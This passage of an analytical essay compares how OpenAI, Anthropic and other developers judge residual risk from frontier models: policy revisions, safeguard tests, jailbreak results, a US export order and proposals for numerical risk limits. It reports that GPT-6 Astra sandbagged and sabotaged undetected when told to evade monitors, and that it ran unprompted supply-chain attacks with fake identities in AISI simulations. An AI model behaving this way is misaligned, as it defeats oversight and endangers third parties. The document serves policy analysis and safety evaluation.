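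Karnofsky also makes an argument that does not depend on competitors. He reports that the old policy distorted Anthropic's own risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he believes staff can describe risk more honestly when a high estimate does not automatically stop the company's work.

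This is a good reason to separate the people who estimate risk from those whom a high estimate would hurt, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences of a high estimate. If a finding of high risk changes nothing, staff can report it freely, but the report protects the public only if someone else acts on it. Williams and Freund doubt that anyone would. They expect a report that admits unacceptable risk and still justifies deployment to draw less reaction than a pause would.

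### The dispute over version 3

Critics object that under any clause of this kind, every developer can cite the others. If each weakens its safeguards because the others' are weak, the total risk rises, although no single developer's decision seems to have caused it. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use version 3 as an excuse to lower their own commitments, without adopting the Roadmap and Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced with it.

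Karnofsky replies that, in his view, no frontier company would pause or significantly slow its development because of a policy like this, so admitting it does little harm. He would rather have companies compete on the quality of their published risk assessments than on the strictness of promises they would abandon under pressure. He would also rather revise the policy openly and early, because invoking an exception at the last moment would show other companies that they can drop commitments as soon as keeping them is inconvenient.

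Williams and Freund also came to a more favourable view after some initial doubt. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that the company will not keep. If Anthropic had kept the old promise and relied on its exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot. Version 3 does not remove that incentive, because Anthropic may still justify a release by marginal risk, but the new version adds a vote and a public explanation when that argument plays a major role.

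Williams and Freund report that some people had understood the old pause commitment as binding and now doubt the new commitments. They say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for it. He rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, because he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year. This shows that revision is slow, but Anthropic can still drop a commitment before having to act on it.

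Regulation that binds every developer is the obvious remedy if competition is the problem, and critics argue that Anthropic has not pursued it hard enough. Williams and Freund say its efforts fall short of what its own reasoning calls for. A commenter on Karnofsky's post quoted a forum user, MalcolmMcLeod, who accused Karnofsky and Amodei of shirking responsibility on government regulation. Karnofsky accepts that "we can't leave this up to the companies" and thinks version 3 gives regulators an accurate message. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. The proposal answers part of the criticism, though it came nine months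 after Anthropic gave up its own commitment.

The baseline for the comparison also rises with every release. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a developer at the frontier partly causes those risks. If its new model pushes a rival to release early with weak safeguards, the rival's model becomes part of the baseline for the developer's next release. Anthropic can reply that its duty to report absolute risk would make the rise visible, but its policy sets no level of absolute risk at which it must stop relying on the comparison.

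Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a rival's safeguards are weaker, and even the developer making the comparison may not know. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic finds it very hard to learn the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even the capabilities of their models, especially those in training or internal use. OpenAI promises rigorous confirmation before it uses its clause, but the evidence needed for an unreleased model would usually be inside the rival company.

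Some of the evidence about the developer's own side is also hidden. Zinner reports that METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report with access to the unredacted text, thought the public version understated how much AI research was speeding up. METR also listed Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of redactions. Anthropic said it made those redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, so competition both makes the comparison relevant and keeps some of the evidence private.

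Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. Karnofsky defends not requiring outside review earlier, arguing that few organisations are both qualified and free of ties to Anthropic, and that an unreasonable reviewer could damage the company in ways it could not easily counter in public. Williams and Freund respond that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until more such organisations develop, and that it could do more to help them, for instance by committing to work with them.

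A reviewer who sees only one company's files could check its claims about its own models but not its claims about other developers' models. Anthropic's preferred arrangement would solve this by having third parties oversee all frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate. A body with confidential access to every developer's evidence could compare their models' risks directly and notice when several developers were each using the others to justify weaker safeguards.

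## How OpenAI and Anthropic judged safeguards in releases of 2025 and 2026

Until a body like that exists, outsiders have to judge the rules by what developers publish when they release a model or hold one back. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of such decisions. Each covers what the model could do, which safeguards the company added, how it tested them and what it concluded about the remaining risk.

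### Claude Opus 4, the first release under ASL-3

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. It explained in its announcement that its policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which relied mainly on training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

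ASL-3 added classifiers that scan conversations, along with stronger security for the model weights. Anthropic's policy required the deployment safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's abilities. To meet this standard, Anthropic focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions without being redesigned for each one.

In a separate report on these safeguards, Anthropic presented its evidence on the seven criteria in its policy. Human testers had attacked earlier versions of the classifiers on a large scale. Anthropic then used automated evaluations, hired attackers and a bounty for jailbreaks to test the versions it planned to release. It also assessed how well its staff closed new jailbreaks. An appendix gave early results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. Such a trial measures how much the model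 helps a person after the filters have failed, which is closer to residual risk than a count of blocked questions is.

Anthropic judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole and released Opus 4. Its policy deliberately set no pass mark for the attack tests, so readers could check that Anthropic had evidence for each criterion but not what evidence would have stopped the release. The ASL-3 requirement did not visibly delay Opus 4, because the protections were ready when the model was. It did change what Anthropic sold, since without it the policy would have allowed a release with refusal training alone.

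### What OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do

GPT-6 Astra put more strain on OpenAI's framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It confirmed the finding on September 1 and released the model two days later. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

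OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

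The other evidence was strong but less uniform. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI took the cautious view of these mixed results and rated the model Critical.

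In biology, OpenAI compared Astra's scores with numerical cutoffs. For example, Astra scored about 56% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, where the cutoff was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded three of the four cutoffs for the High level, though it exceeded one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. It missed all four cutoffs for Critical, most of which OpenAI set with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI called the cutoffs indicative and expects to revise them, but readers can still compare each score with its cutoff and question either one.

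### Astra's safeguards and the bar they had to meet

OpenAI designed its new cyber safeguards to keep malicious users from getting attack tools and to keep Astra from attacking systems unprompted. To stop malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and screened conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picks out sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model then blocks any answer that breaks the rules. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

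OpenAI also varied the protections by user. Accounts that look risky get a version of the model that refuses more, and vetted defenders can apply for wider access through its Daybreak programme. With this wider access, Astra completed 92% of the tasks in OpenAI's tests that asked for a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 2.4% without it. Much of the remaining risk may therefore depend on how well OpenAI vets these users and protects their accounts. Its threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

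OpenAI relied more on monitoring in its release of Astra, although the model had become harder to monitor. To catch unauthorised actions, the company added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or step in only after the harm has happened. For some requests, it can't stop the task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol did. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI had seen such behaviour mostly in tests that asked for it.

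These safeguards delayed the release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and later said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It restarted a large training run for future versions on August 28, after putting the requirements in place.

The main published results on misuse compare Astra with Sol:

| Test | Protections in place | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Published pass mark |
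|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | Refusal training only | 59.0% | 91.5% | None |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks refused | Refusal training only | 5.8% | 97.3% | None |
| Severe biology jailbreaks refused | Refusal training only | 10.3% | 98.2% | None |
| Harmful biology requests refused, in SecureBio's test | A safeguarded configuration | 66.2% | 82.9% | None |
| Harmless biology requests allowed, in SecureBio's test | A safeguarded configuration | 99% | 95.3% | None |

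OpenAI compared these results only with those of its previous model, Sol. The comparison favours Astra on the jailbreak tests, because OpenAI had used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI made the test somewhat fairer by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training.

Comparing Astra with the previous model, Sol, also can't show that the remaining risk is low enough, because Astra is the more dangerous of the two. The share of cyber jailbreaks that got through fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra, a nearly fivefold reduction. But if refusal training were the only protection, and a successful attacker could do more than five times as much expected harm with Astra, the remaining risk would have risen. OpenAI's test scores do not show whether Astra is that much more dangerous.

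Some safeguards improved much less. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitor, the slower of the two screening stages, performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, an older model. OpenAI did not say how well the monitor had to perform.

OpenAI later introduced two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. It treats both as High in biology, the same level as Astra. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. If OpenAI requires a minimum score on this test for High models, it is no higher than 73.8%. The company could reasonably reply that it judges its safeguards as a whole, so good classifiers can make up for weaker refusals. In that case the minimum applies to the combined system, and OpenAI has not published it.

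OpenAI tested the combined system by attacking it. Its testers replayed old jailbreaks and varied them systematically, and none produced a working attack on the benchmark. They also searched for new techniques and found some that got the model to help write attacks, which OpenAI says it then addressed. One part of this testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding one take an attacker "considerable time and effort." This is the closest its account of the safeguards comes to setting a bar, which OpenAI could have stated in hours or dollars but did not.

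On September 1, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", while a new wave of attack tests was still under way. The Safety Advisory Group, which had an internal Safeguards Report, recommended the release, and OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary that left out details that might help attackers. The summary lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It gives no probability for any of them, with or without safeguards. The internal report may contain pass marks, since under OpenAI's framework staff are supposed to choose them, but outsiders can't tell whether staff did so before the results came in.

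### What outside testers found

Outsiders tested Astra's safeguards and, in separate exercises, tested the model with some or all of them switched off. Only the safeguard tests give direct evidence about the risk that remained after release.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran the two tests of a safeguarded configuration listed in the table. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, so about one in six got through. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time. The two organisations used different questions and scoring methods, and SecureBio had noted in its review of Sol that failing answers vary a great deal in how dangerous they are. With a pass mark of 95%, Astra would have failed SecureBio's test and passed OpenAI's, so a useful pass mark has to specify the questions as well as the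 percentage.

Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users don't learn. None of the four found a jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. This is good evidence for the safeguards, because the testers were experienced and had better access than an attacker would. To rate severity, OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, and then how much of the model's ability survives. But it did not publish the cutoff, so readers can't tell how severe a jailbreak the testers could have found without it counting.

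The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested what Astra would do without its cyber classifiers. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test, and used other AI models to simulate the whole setting so that Astra could not touch a real system. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it behaved this way more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

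This result appears to conflict with OpenAI's own tests of the same tendency. OpenAI gave its models impossible or very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so both results can be correct. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

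AISI switched off the classifiers meant to block such actions, so its figure does not describe the public version of Astra. The figure is still relevant to the model's own alignment, which OpenAI describes as its "primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. If that alignment is weaker than it appeared in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI depends more on a monitor that may react too late.

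In December, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test of raw hacking ability, also with the cyber safeguards disabled. The test used a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, and that it was AISI's hardest test of this kind so far. Like SecureBio's tests of Astra's biological knowledge with the classifiers off, the result is evidence about inherent risk. AISI warned that its results do not reflect performance in public use.

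### How Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the remaining risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports each cover several models and rate the remaining risk from each threat. The second in the series, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covers February to July. It deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and known and novel chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic rates risk in words, and it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating for known weapons also got worse, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, reports that neither rating went above "low". In August, Anthropic rated the risk from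 automated research "low", with less confidence than before. For novel weapons, Anthropic relied in the September system card on its judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the capability threshold.

Readers disagree about the earlier rating for automated research. The blog commentary records it as "low" in both reports, but METR (2026), in its May review of the February report, read Anthropic as concluding that the risk was "very low". METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument and about how Anthropic interpreted its evidence on staff use of the model. In September, Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with a rating of "low".

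Anthropic's argument about misalignment is a chain of claims, and the main ones are also stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A reader could take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a 60% chance of prevention, which gives a 0.4% chance (1% × 40%) that a misaligned model exists and the safeguards would fail. Taking them to mean 10% and 50% also fits the ordinary meaning of the words, but gives 5%, more than twelve times as much. The true risk of catastrophe would be lower than either figure, since a misaligned model might never attempt one, but the argument has other steps stated in words that widen the range.

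The tests behind the ratings have also become less useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests of research tasks "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic made this point about Model 2, which it had no plans to release outside the company. Once models reach a test's maximum score, the developer can no longer use it to measure how far a new model exceeds the last one, so risk may rise while the rating stays at "low".

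The rating for known weapons worsened because a safeguard had not been running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed this when it wrote the February report. In August, it disclosed the problem and downgraded its earlier verdict. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added danger may have been slight. But the classifiers were central to the ASL-3 protections introduced with Opus 4, and the February assessment of how well they worked had assumed that they were on.

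A numerical estimate would also have been wrong, but to correct it Anthropic would have had to publish a new figure, which readers could have compared with the old one. A downgrade expressed in words might reflect a doubling of risk or a hundredfold increase.

None of this stopped Anthropic from releasing models. It put Fable 5.1 on general sale on September 1, eighteen days after the August report, and stated that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was now "low rather than very low". Anthropic therefore does not require this risk to be "very low" before it releases a model. Outsiders can infer little else about how much risk it tolerates. Its policy also lets it weigh benefits against risk, so it might have accepted more or less risk for a model with different uses.

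The reports are valuable as disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was sceptical of them at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he concluded that Anthropic was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. One example is the classifier gap, which few outsiders could have found.

### The US order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement that a model was safe to sell. The case began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. On June 9 it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, with strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. It gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards.

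Three days later the government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States. According to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic said it had to suspend the model for every customer to comply. The government had reportedly acted on warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that drew out cyber abilities the safeguards should have blocked.

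Anthropic objected. It accepted that Fable could be jailbroken, but argued that no developer could currently make a model perfectly robust, and that Fable's safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If users could easily bypass them, the public had access to something close to the version Anthropic had withheld.

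Anthropic's defence has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, because a more capable model can leave more risk even with better safeguards. The Center's objection addresses the remaining risk, but it depends on the word "easily". A jailbreak that takes an expert team weeks to find leaves much less risk than one that anybody can copy from a forum, and a report that a jailbreak exists is not enough to tell which kind it is.

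Anthropic restored both models on July 1. If its claim about robustness is right, they could still be jailbroken, so the government presumably accepted some remaining risk. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the arrangement that emerged from this and similar cases a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement. In such a system, officials make the same judgement as the developer's own committee about whether safeguards are sufficient, and companies need to know the government's standard as much as the public does.

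Anthropic was more cautious in some of its next decisions about safeguards. Because Fable 5.1 was more capable, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for its cyber classifiers and accepted that they would block some harmless work. They still interrupted harmless work less often than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A wider margin is the right response to a more capable model, but readers can't judge whether this one was wide enough without knowing the level from which Anthropic measured it.

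### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on November 9, 2026. The company said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology made general release possible. Three weeks later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches. He said this was because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that the company believes more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

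Anthropic's pause in releases has no fixed length and will last until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a separate decision to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the training delay. CyberScoop's headline mistakenly applies the six-week figure to the release pause. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

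The announcement describes a standard that "more capable models require," so the standard must rise with capability. This rules out a simple reduction standard, under which the same proportional cut in risk would be enough for every model. The wording is consistent with a return standard or a fixed limit, both of which require safeguards to remove a larger share of the added risk as models improve. A rising standard also explains how Anthropic could sell Fable 5.2 in early November and hold back its successors by the end of the month without contradicting itself.

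In the passage announcing the pause, Amodei gave neither the classifiers' score nor the score they would have to reach. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that developers can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them "very small", so Anthropic accepts some risk. According to CyberScoop, independent evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They may be able to learn what the standard is and whether Anthropic applies it when releases resume.

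### What a delay can reveal

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that safeguard requirements can hold back a valuable product. OpenAI delayed Astra's release by weeks while it strengthened protections, and Anthropic paused its launches less than two weeks after going public, when delays are especially costly. Before these delays, critics of the policies could suspect that a committee would call any safeguards sufficient once a launch date approached.

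The policies may deserve only part of the credit for the delay and the pause. OpenAI tied its delay to its framework, but it was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which had embarrassed the company and led it to tighten security before it knew that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic's published policy did not require its pause. The company held itself to a standard that neither its commitments nor its recommendations define as a measurable level, so it could lower the standard later without changing the policy.

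A delay can still help locate the bar. If a developer finds one set of safeguards inadequate and a later set adequate for the same model, its bar must lie between them. Suppose Astra had refused 80% of the cyber jailbreaks in early August, OpenAI had judged this too low, and it had then accepted 91.5%. Readers would know that, other safeguards being equal, the minimum was above 80% and no higher than 91.5%. OpenAI published results for the safeguards it accepted and compared them with an older model's results. The older model had a lower capability rating, so its results give no such lower bound.

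Anthropic will have the same opportunity when it resumes general releases. It could publish its classifiers' scores on a set of attacks from when it paused and from when it went ahead. The two scores would give attackers little help, because they would not show which attacks succeeded. Outsiders could not tell from them how much risk Anthropic had accepted, since a classifier score is only one part of the risk, but they could notice if the company accepted a lower score for a more dangerous model the next time.

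## Missing numerical limits on residual risk, and proposals to set them

To show how much risk it accepts, a developer would have to state a risk tolerance, as a probability of harm of a given severity, because its classifiers' scores alone don't show this. None of the twelve developers with a published policy has stated one.

### Twelve policies without a stated probability

The best evidence comes from a study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. They scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governance. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it contained nothing relevant, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. Two researchers scored the policies,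 and two others checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing risk, the area that includes risk tolerance. To explain the difference, Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow good governance practices from banks or airlines but mostly have not, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This explains missing estimates better than missing limits, because a developer can state how much risk it will accept before anyone can measure that risk well.

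On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the rest scored below 10%. Even the higher scores were mostly for qualitative statements. Meta came first because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. On the narrower criterion of stating a tolerance as probability and severity together, no developer scored above 10%. Meta scored 10% for saying it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risk. OpenAI and Magic also scored 10%, for putting rough numbers on severe harm, but they didn't say how likely a harm of that size could be. Hardly any developer described how it would choose a tolerance or whose advice it would seek.

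The results for safeguards were similar. No developer scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Google DeepMind scored higher, at 50%, on protecting model weights because it refers to RAND's security levels. No developer had a numerical risk tolerance to aim for, so none justified in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below such a level.

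Stelling and colleagues read only the published policies, so the scores don't reflect limits a company sets privately or whether it follows its own policy. They also scored whether a provision exists, not how good it is, so a developer with a numerical tolerance of 50% a year could have scored well. Choosing between a score of 25% and one of 50% on a criterion is a matter of judgement. SaferAI also has a stake in the criteria, which come from a proposal its own staff wrote, and it helped G42 write the policy that came third. These limitations affect the rankings much more than the main finding, because any reader can check whether a policy contains a probability of harm.

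### Revisions since the study

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all since revised their policies or published new ones, but their new rules on release still describe the permitted risk in words such as "acceptable", "moderate" or "significantly more likely". Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still base most decisions about acceptable risk on capability thresholds, without stating a likelihood and severity of harm.

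In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk, as OpenAI does for some of its risks. It will then apply acceptance criteria that include "a margin of security", but the sections on assessing and accepting risk give no figure for those criteria. xAI also writes that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict. A company that estimates a probability for its own use has already done the harder part of the work. It could also publish a limit to compare the estimate with, so that outsiders would know what result should stop a release.

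Several documents set a numerical threshold for the severity of a harm but not for its probability. OpenAI specifies how many deaths or how much damage makes a harm severe. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) focused on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, without giving a probability for "non-trivial." California's law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis, and likewise gives no probability for "material."

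Other numbers in the policies measure capabilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind once used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example for a similar threshold, but Stelling and colleagues report that the next version of its policy referred only to "historical rates". These figures help determine when a model needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

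### Why a ceiling on answers is not a limit on risk

xAI came closest to an exception. In its August 2025 policy, xAI described an internal test of harmless and restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which it had built with SecureBio. Its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment were to keep the model's answer rate below 1 in 20 on the restricted questions. This is a measurable threshold for a safeguard, so Stelling and colleagues were wrong to say that no developer had one. The June 2026 framework says only that xAI may use public and internal tests in this area, and its account of how xAI accepts risk does not repeat the figure.

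A rate of 1 in 20 still doesn't limit risk, because it is a share of questions, and risk also depends on how many people seek help and what they can do with the answers. Suppose that ten people a year seek help with a weapon, that full help would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and that one in twenty of them gets it. The model then adds 0.0005 expected attacks a year. If a thousand people seek help from a much stronger model, and full help raises each person's chance by 1 in 10, the same rate adds five expected attacks a year. xAI's criterion is the same for both models, although the second adds 10,000 times as much risk.

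The average also doesn't show which questions the model answers. A model that answers 20 of 500 restricted questions, or 4%, might do so at random, so that an attacker rarely gets the particular help they need. Or it might always answer the same 20 questions, all about obtaining one controlled material, and refuse the rest. Both models pass, but the second would greatly help anyone whose only obstacle was obtaining that material. The result also depends on which questions the test includes. A model that answers 40 of the 500 fails at 8%, but if the developer adds another 500 questions that the model easily refuses, the same model passes at 4%.

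Test conditions also matter. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the policy, points out that xAI did not say whether testers would use jailbreaks. Tests without jailbreaks mainly show how the model responds to plain requests, and a serious attacker would also try jailbreaks. The version on the forum LessWrong calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety.

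That critique also shows how a company can loosen a numerical limit after setting it. xAI's other deployment criterion was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. For Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, xAI wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The critique objects that the criterion contained no exception for intended use. xAI departed from its rule despite the fixed limit, but the limit made the departure easy to see.

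### Three proposals for a limit

A refusal rate can help to limit risk if someone works out which rate keeps the probability of harm below a chosen level. Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024, and two more proposals followed in 2025. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, is the SaferAI proposal behind the scoring criteria. *Risk Tiers*, by Caputo, Campos and colleagues, is a memo that followed a meeting at the University of Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

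| Proposal | Who would choose the limit | Units | Illustrative figure | What the limit would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Regulators, with companies experimenting in the meantime | Likelihood of a harm of given severity over a set period, usually as an increase in percentage points | None recommended | Where to put capability thresholds, and part of each release decision |
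| Campos and colleagues | Regulators through a democratic process, or developers until then | Probability and severity per year, in money or lives, or the yearly probability of a described scenario | Less than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage (fictional) | How well safeguards must work at each level of capability |
| Caputo and colleagues | Governments, after public debate | "X% chance of Y harm", in lives, money or another measure | A 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable | Which tier a system falls into, and so which safeguards it needs |

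All of the figures are examples. None of the three groups recommends a number for regulators to adopt.

#### What the number would measure

A probability means little unless we know which events it covers. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with American rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which permits about the same total risk. An AI developer with a limit of 0.2% a year for each of ten kinds of attack would likewise allow about 2% in all.

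A limit on risk also depends on the period and place it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit companies' planning, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A limit on harm within twelve months would miss an attack in a model's fourth year, even if the terrorist got crucial help from the model in its first. A regulator could avoid this by counting the probability that help given during the year eventually leads to an attack. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on people near the plant, but a model with customers worldwide can contribute to harm anywhere.

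A limit on added risk also has to be in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise means many more extra deaths when the cause is heart attacks than when it is shark attacks. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" could mean either a relative or an absolute increase, and a limit in percentage points would remove the ambiguity.

Some people object that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that no company can foresee or answer for everything its customers do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept this concern and suggest that a limit could cover only harms that follow directly from developing, deploying or using a model, which would include harm to the victims of an AI-assisted attack but not job losses caused by AI. They think limits are most warranted where a single event could do large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer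 and the user.

#### From a limit to a required safeguard

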